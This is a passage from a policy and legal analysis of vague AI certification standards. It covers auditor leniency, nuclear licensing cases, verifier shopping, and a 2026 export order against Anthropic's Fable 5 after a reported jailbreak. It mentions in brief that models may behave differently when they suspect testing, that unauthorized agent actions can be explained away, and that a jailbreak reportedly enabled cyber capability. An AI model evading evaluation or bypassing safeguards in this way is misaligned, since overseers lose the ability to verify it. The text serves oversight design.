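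Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, gave experienced auditors a case that depended on whether the client could "reasonably estimate" an amount. Under accounting standards, meeting that test can lower or raise reported profits. A company generally has to record a probable loss once it can reasonably estimate it, which lowers profits, but it may be able to record a sale early if it can reasonably estimate how many customers will return the product, which raises them. The experimenters varied which kind of standard applied, so deciding that the client could make the estimate supported the aggressive method for some auditors and the conservative method for others.

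The experiment also varied how risky the client was for the auditor, in terms of lawsuits and damage to reputation. Auditors allowed the aggressive method when the risk was moderate and required the conservative method when it was high, and in each case they interpreted the phrase to justify their choice. The phrase hardly constrained the auditors, who used it as a respectable reason for the decision their incentives favored.

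This is good evidence that auditors can justify almost any decision under a vague test, at least when the case is arguable to begin with. It is also evidence that vagueness alone does not lead to approval, since auditors made strict decisions under the same vague wording once they had more to fear from being lenient.

Replacing a vague standard with a number may not make certifiers stricter. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments in which tax practitioners decided whether the legal support for a client's position was strong enough to meet a professional standard. Some were given a vague verbal threshold and others a stricter numerical one. Those with the verbal threshold interpreted its wording generously. Those with the numerical threshold interpreted the evidence generously instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive. A certifier applying a limit of 1 unauthorized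 action in 1,000 scenarios could do the same by deciding that an unapproved email was a misunderstanding and that a logging tool had probably crashed, so neither counts toward the limit.

Numerical thresholds seem to help more in practice than in laboratory experiments. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 audit managers and partners, who described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings. The paper reports how often the auditors made the client correct the accounts, and the table converts those figures to show how often they let the attempt stand. A "structured" attempt is one in which the client changed the transaction itself to fit the standard, for example by rewriting a contract.

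| Accounting standard | Attempts let stand, not structured | Attempts let stand, structured | All attempts let stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 61% of 292 | 67% of 21 | 61% of 313 |
| Precise | 38% of 156 | 85% of 46 | 49% of 202 |

Precise standards helped auditors refuse when a client had simply reported something it shouldn't have, but they helped the client when it had arranged its business to meet the standard's exact terms. Clients did this much more often under precise standards (46 of 202 attempts) than under imprecise ones (21 of 313). Overall, auditors still allowed fewer attempts under precise standards. However, the auditors chose which cases to describe, so these figures may not reflect their ordinary work.

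One reason the auditors gave for letting attempts stand under imprecise standards was that the matter was subjective and they couldn't prove the client wrong. In principle, auditors don't need to prove that. They are supposed to be satisfied that the accounts are right, but a vague standard can easily lead them to approve accounts unless they can prove them wrong.

Precedents could make up for some of the vagueness. In another experiment in Nelson's review, auditors generally followed earlier decisions when those decisions agreed, but tended to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment when they were mixed. An AI certifier would start with no precedents and add perhaps ten a year, so a developer could probably find one that suited it.

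Even under imprecise standards, the surveyed auditors required corrections in 39% of cases where people were trying to manipulate their accounts. The auditors were very lenient, but they did not approve accounts automatically.

### When vagueness makes people more careful

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011), chief financial officers reported less aggressively and agreed with each other more under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. A strong audit committee (the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts) made them less aggressive only under the more precise standard.

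The officers had to classify a lease. At the time, accountants treated a lease that covered most of a machine's useful life as a purchase on credit, which added a debt to the company's accounts. The American standard set the threshold at 75% of the machine's life, while the international standard set it at the "major part" of that life. A company with a 74% lease could justify leaving the debt off its accounts by citing the American number alone, but under the international wording it would have to explain to an auditor or a regulator why 74% wasn't the major part of the machine's life.

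So a bright line can offer protection that a vague phrase doesn't. This fits the earlier experiment better than it might seem to, because auditors facing a risky client also became stricter under a vague phrase. The most important factor may be whether the person deciding expects somebody to challenge a lenient decision. A vague standard is frightening to someone who expects a challenge, because no decision is clearly safe, but convenient for someone who doesn't.

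The type of decision-maker may matter too. The financial officers were preparing their own company's accounts for others to check, while the auditors and tax advisers were deciding how far to go along with a client.

In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated part of the lease experiment with 135 senior accountants and finance chiefs from the United States and Bangladesh. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants had to judge whether the renewal price was low enough for the extra year to count. If the asset lasted ten years, counting that year would raise the lease from 70% to 80% of the asset's life. Treating the lease as an ordinary rental would let the company meet its profit forecast. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely a rental) to 10 (definitely a purchase).

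The experimenters told half the participants that managers could sell their company stock at any time, and the other half that managers had to hold it for at least five years. Under the vague standard, participants were more willing to keep the debt off the accounts when managers had to hold their stock, with an average rating of 5.1 compared with 6.9 when managers could sell at any time. Under the 75% rule, the difference was in the opposite direction and too small to be statistically significant. The earlier finding held with short-term incentives but reversed with long-term ones.

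That result suggests that vague wording makes decisions more sensitive to incentives, rather than consistently more lenient or more strict. The explanation that people fear being challenged is less well supported. Agoglia and colleagues found support for it when they questioned their participants, but Hunter and colleagues found no sign that worry about regulators explained their results. Concern for the economic substance of the lease explained part of those results. Some people may simply take the purpose of a standard more seriously when they have no number to justify their decisions, much as Waldron would expect.

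An AI certifier's incentives would depend on who could challenge its decisions. A developer can usually sue over a refusal, while members of the public may have no way to sue over an approval. The developer also has the money and technical records to argue its case. A disaster that exposed a bad approval might take years to happen, or might never happen. Unless legislators arrange for someone to review approvals, a certifier will usually resemble the auditor with a moderately risky client more than the finance chief who expects questions.

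### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a safety regulator allowed something it had come close to forbidding. In August 2001, after cracks had turned up in tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors either to inspect, by 31 December, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel or to explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown already planned for the end of March 2002.

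The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, and on 21 November the director of its reactor office sent the draft to the commissioners for information. Eight days later the director accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February if it took some extra precautions, and the agency never issued the order.

After the plant shut down, workers found cracked tubes. On 7 March, they also found a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel lid, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten away the steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there. Engineers had not designed this lining to hold back the pressure, and it had started to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

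The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the decision to drop the order and reported in December 2002. Richard Meserve, the agency's chairman, wrote an angry reply for the commissioners, and Meserve (2003) reprints Bell's findings alongside the objections to them. Bell's most important finding was that the agency seemed to demand "absolute proof" of danger before it would shut a plant down, although it had adopted no formal policy requiring this. He considered the demand unreasonable.

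The legal test requires the NRC to have reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, so a lack of assurance is enough reason to act. If the staff instead wait for proof of danger, missing evidence favors the plant. According to Bell, the burden of proof had shifted in this way without any change to the statute or the regulations.

Bell also found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the delay "in large part". He described how the staff lost the argument over the date. They had chosen 31 December because it gave plants a practical five months to prepare, but then had to explain why it was more significant for safety than 1 January, which it wasn't. Almost any deadline is arbitrary at the margin, and officials can hold to one only if they don't have to justify it again in every case. In Schauer's terms, the date was never entrenched, so officials treated it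 as a rule of thumb and gave it up when a company challenged it.

Meserve rejected nearly all of this. The agency's experts had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety problem for a few more weeks, and the cracks were about as bad as they had predicted when the plant was inspected. Nobody involved in the agency's decision knew about the hole, so blaming them for it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The commissioners denied that they needed absolute proof and insisted that they would have issued the order if FirstEnergy hadn't justified the delay. They conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood the extra precautions better.

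The hole doesn't show that the staff misjudged the cracks, but GAO's criticism is about how they made the decision. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so the staff borrowed guidance for changing a license, which listed safety factors without specifying how to use them. They first concluded that the plant did not meet several of the factors, then allowed the delay without making clear whether the plant now met them. They took more than a year to provide a rationale. Their estimate of the risk was higher than the agency generally accepted, and GAO's consultants concluded that even this estimate was too low.

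GAO concluded that it "could not judge whether the agency's decision was reasonable", even though it had access to internal emails, notes and briefing slides and had hired three professors of nuclear engineering. This strongly supports the claim that an agency can grant approval under an undefined test without visibly breaking the law. The NRC objected that the draft of GAO's report lacked a balanced perspective (NRC 2004). It also rejected GAO's recommendation that it write guidance for shutdown decisions.

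The case is weaker evidence that approval becomes routine, because it concerns one decision about one plant, and FirstEnergy had to shut the plant down about six weeks earlier than it wanted. The trouble was also more than a lack of numbers, since the staff had a deadline and a usual limit on risk but were free to depart from both.

### False readings under a clear limit

The best counterexample to the argument comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors passed polluting factories under a clear rule. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The limit for particulates, the main air pollutant in the study, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter of chimney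 gas, so nobody had to decide what level was adequate.

In a study of 473 factories, the researchers left about half under the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. Independent staff then measured the pollution again. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the particulate limit, but the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which let the factory pass and still looked plausible.

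For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if they were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory.

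The Gujarat case shows that pressure to approve can produce false approvals even when the law is clear. If a legislature replaced "adequately aligned" with a numerical threshold but let developers choose and pay whoever measured compliance, it might gain very little.

But the researchers could prove the auditors wrong by putting a meter in the same chimney. If the law had required "adequately clean" emissions, a second visit would have produced only another opinion, and the first auditor could have defended the original one. A vague standard lets an auditor give a bad approval by judging generously, without the risk of lying about a fact that somebody might check. Vagueness therefore explains why bad approvals go undetected better than it explains why they happen.

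This advantage of clear rules depends on being able to repeat the measurement. Somebody could rerun the 1,000 scenarios that wording A prescribes and catch a certifier that had invented the result. That would be harder if the model behaved differently whenever it suspected a test, or if the developer had since changed the model.

### Developers that choose their verifier

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers hire their own IVO, as factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The IVOs' approved plans could differ, so a developer whose model had three incidents would have reason to choose an IVO with a limit of 5 over an IVO with a limit of 1.

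Choice matters even if every IVO is honest and strict. Suppose there are five of them and each has a 20% chance of finding a borderline developer's safety measures adequate, independently of the others. A developer that had to accept whichever IVO the government assigned would have a 20% chance of a favorable opinion. If it could sound them all out first and hire the most sympathetic, the chance that at least one would be favorable is

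1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Shopping for a favorable IVO doesn't require any IVO to change its mind to please a client. Vague wording makes this shopping more useful because it allows honest IVOs to disagree about the same evidence.

The small number of clients makes automatic approval more likely. Only about five companies would be large enough to need an IVO. If three IVOs divided those five, at least one would have at most one client, and it could lose all its business by issuing a harsh report. A big accounting firm can usually survive losing a client, but the surveyed auditors still let at least half of the attempts through.

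Besides its licensing rules, the bill would have GAO report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the developers. These protections would probably deter crude favoritism, but they would do less about an IVO that sincerely held lenient views, which might be why a developer had hired it. The July bill also limits the damage, since a developer could release its model whatever the IVO concluded. Under the MONITOR Act, release depends on approval, so a developer would gain much more from a favorable opinion and from being free to choose who gives it.

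Khan raises the same problem about the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal, where the developer would hire and pay the auditor. The usual remedies are to make developers change auditors regularly or to have someone else choose the auditor. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, although they might still want to work for the developer later.

### Approval when time runs out

A model can also be released because nobody finishes evaluating it. OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and it would have to finish by a deadline set in law. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, developers could "deploy without penalty".

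This is a company's proposal, not a bill, but a legislature could easily copy the deadline into a stricter scheme. Suppose the legislature gave CAISI eight weeks, and CAISI had two teams that each needed six weeks to evaluate a model. If three developers submitted models in the same week, the third model would have to wait until the end of week six for a team to start on it. The deadline would pass two weeks later, and the developer could release the model with only a third of the evaluation done. This could happen without any developer planning it, though one with a doubtful model could see the advantage of submitting it when everybody else did.

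Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The draft law behind the FRONTIER Act implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts at salaries that compete with the industry's, not paying for computing power.

Approval is most clearly automatic when a deadline expires, because no official has to find the model adequate. A precise test would not prevent this, but an undefined test makes it more likely because evaluators have no clear point at which to stop. A team that has to run 1,000 scenarios knows when it has finished, but one that has to decide whether a model is adequately aligned can always think of another experiment, and the developer can always send another 200 pages to consider. If the team keeps going, time runs out and the developer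 may release the model. If it stops early to meet the deadline, it has to accept whatever evidence it has by then, which a standard as vague as "adequate" allows.

There are decent reasons for the deadline. Without one, CAISI could hold up a model indefinitely by never finishing its test, and OpenAI argues against having a single institution as gatekeeper. Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline instead of approving the model automatically. An extension would cover a brief delay, but it would not help much if CAISI were short of staff all year, because the extensions would run out too and the legislature would still have to decide what happens then. If the developer had to keep waiting, a harmless model could stay off the market because the government had not hired enough people to test it.

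## Why an undefined test can permit arbitrary refusal

If a standard doesn't define how much evidence is enough to show that a model is adequately aligned, a certifier that wants to keep the model off the market can call almost any evidence too little. The same vague wording lets a certifier that wants to approve the model accept almost any respectable evidence.

A refusal isn't arbitrary just because the model was good. If a bad approval does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, as in the earlier example, a certifier that is only 90% sure of each of ten models should refuse all ten, although nine of them would probably have been fine. In this section, a refusal is arbitrary if any of the following is true:

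- The certifier treats like cases differently, for example by refusing a model that took unauthorized actions in 2% of scenarios after approving a rival's at 3% on the same test.
- The certifier keeps demanding evidence without saying what would satisfy it.
- The real reason is not safety. The certifier might have a grudge against the developer or want to help a competitor.

A certifier can be extremely strict without refusing models arbitrarily. If it announced that it required 95% confidence that a model's failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000, it would reject many models. But a developer would know that passing required about 30,000 independent tests with no failures, and could decide whether to run them.

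### The argument for arbitrary refusal

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence that a model is aligned always leaves some doubt.
2. An undefined test doesn't fix how much doubt is too much, so any remaining doubt can justify a refusal.
3. Certifiers sometimes have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with safety.
4. Outsiders usually can't tell a refusal made for those reasons from a cautious one.
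5. Therefore a certifier can refuse arbitrarily without visibly breaking the law.

The first premise is hard to dispute because more clean tests reduce the doubt but don't remove it, and no number of them can eliminate the doubt that comes from evaluation awareness.

The second goes a little too far. "Adequate" does not mean "perfect", and in the nuclear cases the D.C. Circuit agreed that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. A certifier that refused a model merely because some doubt remained would be misreading the law. But this constrains the certifier little in practice, because it can justify the refusal by saying that the doubt is too large.

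Whether the third premise holds depends on who the certifier is. A private verifier has little to gain from refusing for bad reasons, because it would lose a client. A government official may have a political quarrel with a company or want something from it. Officials also fear blame for a disaster, but that would make them too cautious with every developer rather than lead them to favor some over others. Arbitrary refusal is therefore mainly a danger with government certifiers, and automatic approval is probably the greater danger with private ones.

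The fourth premise is weaker for refusals than for approvals, because a refused developer has the resources to contest the decision and can compare its treatment with its competitors'. But a certifier that makes ten decisions a year, each about a different model, can nearly always find some difference between two cases, such as a switched-off logging tool, and call it decisive.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is the clearest case in which opponents used an adequacy test to stop a finished project. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the Long Island Lighting Company spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the plant.

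The NRC began requiring emergency plans for the area around a plant as part of licensing only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its new regulation called for "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Whether measures can be taken depends on roads, buses and hospitals, but judging whether they will be taken meant predicting the actions of people who mostly worked for the local and state governments.

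In February 1983 Suffolk County asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". The county could be confident of this because it had decided not to prepare. The Shelter Island Reporter's *Suffolk Closeup* recalls that the county had made that decision because an extensive study had led it and the state to conclude that a successful evacuation would be impossible. Long Island is narrow, and its bridges and tunnels to the mainland are all at the western end, so residents east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to escape.

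LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do jobs such as directing traffic. An NRC licensing board sided with the company on many of the planning issues, but found that a private company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan. An appeal board upheld that result. LILCO therefore could not meet the test without the county's help, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the county was free to withhold it. ELR's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987) summarizes the court as holding that the county's refusal did not conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, because LILCO could still apply for a license.

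*Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), a memo John Roberts wrote as a White House lawyer, noted that the county had refused to take part in an exercise to test the plan, although local officials typically join such exercises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which evaluates these exercises, then made no finding about Shoreham. GAO explained that the agency thought it couldn't make one unless the governments participated or LILCO got the legal authority to carry out the whole plan.

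The NRC eventually changed its interpretation, adopting a rule in late 1987 that assumed officials who boycotted the planning would still do their best in a real emergency and would probably follow the utility's plan. In September 1988 a licensing board found reasonable assurance and removed the state, the county and the town of Southampton from one of the proceedings. An NRC spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback in License Quest* that an appeal board had reversed the removal within weeks because the licensing board had no authority to remove them from a case before a different panel.

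The NRC finally authorized Shoreham to operate at full power in April 1989, about six weeks after LILCO had agreed to let a state agency take over the plant for one dollar. The plant never went into commercial service, and the Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of dismantling it at nearly $1 billion.

The NRC never formally refused a full-power license. Opponents won by prolonging the process until the owner gave up. The county's conduct doesn't fit the definition of arbitrary refusal well either, since its stated reason was about safety and may have been correct. The problem was the word "will", which gave a veto to anyone whose cooperation the plan needed. The NRC later removed that veto by predicting that the county would cooperate. The regulation required "reasonable assurance" throughout, and the agency's boards found it missing in 1985 and present in 1988, although neither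 the island's geography nor the county's hostility had changed.

### Whether nuclear licensing amounts to a veto

Critics of the NRC often argue that its licensing process works as a veto even when nobody intends to block a plant. Their most common recent examples are Oklo and NuScale.

The startup Oklo applied in March 2020 to build a very small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. It hoped to show that a reactor producing about 1.5 megawatts of electricity needed much less analysis than a large one. The NRC denied the application in January 2022. It said Oklo's submissions still had "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and which of the reactor's systems mattered for safety, but it left the company free to apply again.

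This looks more like justified caution than a veto. The NRC named the missing subjects, and a regulator that doesn't know what accidents a reactor could have can't reasonably be assured that it would survive them. But the critics have a point about the second kind of arbitrary refusal. The NRC told Oklo which subjects needed more analysis, but neither could tell from "reasonable assurance" how much more would be enough. A company with a new design has to find out by submitting its analysis and waiting for the response.

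NuScale, which designs small modular reactors, did get approval. It submitted its design to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016, the NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the agency certified the design in January 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor developing the information for its application. Some of that work was engineering any builder would have needed, so these figures overstate the cost of regulation.

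The NRC staff completed the NuScale review in roughly the three and a half years they had planned, and the agency certified the design, leaving three technical issues for the plant's eventual builder. When NuScale submitted a more powerful version, the NRC approved it in May 2025, in under two years. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency also licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, but their owners finished only two, so most of these projects failed after approval. Regulation may have helped make them too expensive, which is a different problem from arbitrary refusal.

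The length of such a review is a bigger danger for AI than its cost. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI could afford $500 million, but it could not wait three and a half years for a decision on a model that its next model might replace in seven weeks. Even a review conducted in good faith would have nearly the same effect on a frontier developer as a refusal if it took that long.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

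The closest thing to an arbitrary refusal in AI so far is the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for the general public. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Reuters quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

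On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

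The test in Lutnick's letter was whether there was "an unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use or obtain the models, and "unacceptable" is as vague as "adequate". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also points out that the letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

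Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

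Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed nearly all of this. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

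The order may have been arbitrary, since there is fairly strong evidence that it treated Fable 5 differently from comparable models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. These are mostly Anthropic's own tests, but Commerce published nothing to rebut them.

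The government's best answer is that the cases were not alike. Fable 5's safeguards limited access to the model that Anthropic itself described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a hole in them could matter more than the same hole in a weaker product's safeguards. The reported technique turned out not to unlock those abilities, but on a Friday evening, three days after the release, an official could reasonably have worried that the next one would. That worry would justify a short pause better than it justifies a letter about foreign spies that didn't mention the jailbreak.

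The letter also gave Anthropic little idea of what would end the restriction. Worse, according to the explanation given to Axios, Anthropic's permission depended on work the government had to do. Suffolk County had put LILCO in the same position.

Motive is the hardest part to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. The letter could have come from an official who sincerely feared the jailbreak or from one who wanted to punish the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other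 models were similarly vulnerable. Publishing this would have answered most of the charge of arbitrariness, with little risk if the flaws were as widely known as Anthropic claimed.

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he dropped the license requirement altogether. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. In exchange, the company promised, among other things, to report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

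The filter addressed the problem that officials had described, but helping to write standards for future models did not. An official can extract that kind of concession when the test for lifting a ban is whatever the official finds acceptable. The concessions look sensible, and regulators often attach conditions to permissions. But a less scrupulous official could have used the same leverage to ask for the military access that Anthropic had refused.

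### What courts can check

A developer that faced such an order under an AI statute would probably go to court. American judges can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the leading case on those words is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal highway safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because manufacturers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

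Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to the decision. It may not rely on factors that Congress ruled out, ignore an important part of the problem or offer an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A certifier that refused a model at 2% after approving another at 3% would have to explain why, which it could do by giving a plausible account of why the 2% were worse.

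Judges can also reject a false reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the department's claim that it needed the data to enforce voting rights law was contrived. The challengers had internal documents showing that officials had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. Without such documents, a developer that suspected a certifier of acting on a grudge would have trouble proving it.

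The Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), is the best precedent for a developer whose certifier seems to want perfection. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The statute called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. Four justices said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so the agency first had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk. A fifth justice provided the deciding vote on other grounds.

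The justices gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and the justices left the agency to choose a threshold between them. The agency made the required finding and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The case forced the agency to explain itself, but it also meant that the law allowed ten times as much benzene for several more years.

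This precedent could constrain a certifier less than it did the benzene regulator. The regulator had to justify its rule because it was imposing a new duty on companies. If a licensing statute put the burden of proof on the developer, the certifier could reply that the developer had failed to show that the risk was small.

Courts can also stop an agency from reading a test so loosely that it loses its meaning. In *GUARD v. NRC* (1985), a citizens' group challenged the emergency plan for the San Onofre plant in California. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion begins with the same "can and will be taken" regulation that caused the trouble at Shoreham. One of the more detailed requirements was that "arrangements are made" for treating people who were both contaminated and injured. The NRC had decided that, for members of the public, a list of local medical facilities was enough. The court held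 that listing facilities did not amount to making arrangements with them. A certifier could similarly expect to lose if it treated a developer's list of tests as proof that the model had passed them.

Judges are much more reluctant to second-guess a technical prediction. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which the Supreme Court decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. The Commission couldn't know this, because nobody had built a permanent store. The Court said that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Nearly everything a certifier says about a frontier model would count as such a prediction.

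### Whether a legislature may leave the test undefined

A developer might also argue that the certifier misinterpreted "adequate", or that Congress could not lawfully use such a vague word. Neither argument is likely to succeed.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would probably help only partly with the first. The decision required judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves, ending 40 years in which they had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had written the Shoreham memo, wrote the opinion. But its exception for words like "reasonable" would probably cover "adequate" too, and one of the Court's examples was a nuclear statute that directs the NRC to define safety hazards. In such cases a judge decides how much discretion the agency has and checks that it reasoned properly within those limits. A judge could hold that "adequately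 aligned" doesn't cover a model's political opinions, for example, but would probably leave the acceptable failure rate to the certifier.

The second argument relies on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935.

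In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), businesses challenged the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". A lower court had objected that this gave the agency no way to decide how much pollution was too much, and invited the agency to adopt a clearer principle itself. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. It noted that it had never required Congress to specify precisely how much harm is too much, and added that an agency can't repair an unlawful grant of power by promising to use only part of it. So if "adequately aligned" were an unconstitutional standard, the certifier couldn't fix that by writing good regulations.

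*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that the nondelegation doctrine is still weak. Phone companies pay into a fund for rural, poor and other customers, and the statute requires the fund to be "sufficient" without capping it. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit, but the Court rejected their argument by six votes to three. It reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the regulator may not raise more than the program needs. Although the decision was not unanimous like *Whitman*, a law that required adequate alignment and listed the harms Congress cared about would very probably survive.

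### Urgent, secret and technical decisions

No court ruled on the Fable 5 order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company affected by the shutdown, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and asked a judge to vacate it. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, and Legion then dropped its case. One of Legion's lawyers complained that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

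Officials can end most challenges to a restriction by lifting it before a court rules. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal over export licenses, and vacated the lower court's judgment, after the State Department announced that it would stop denying the company's applications. The company got what it wanted, but later applicants had no ruling to rely on. A short, harmful restriction can therefore escape review, and an official could later impose another under the same undefined test. The July FRONTIER bill would have made this easier by preventing courts from reviewing most challenges to its 45-day provisional orders until a final order replaced them.

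If Legion had continued, it would have met a bigger obstacle in the 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Secretary control items, identify threatening foreign users and restrict exports, as the federal trial court in Washington describes in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020). It also exempts decisions under it from the usual review for arbitrariness, so *State Farm* would not have applied. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, and Legion had a respectable argument for the second. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that letting a foreigner send questions to a model on an American server "exports" anything. But FedEx lost its own case, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. If Congress wants courts to check an AI certifier's reasons, it can start by keeping the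 certifier's powers out of this law.

Courts can still review a decision based on secret evidence, but their review is more limited. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled two years later that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but no opposing engineer is there to explain why a jailbreak is less alarming than it sounds.

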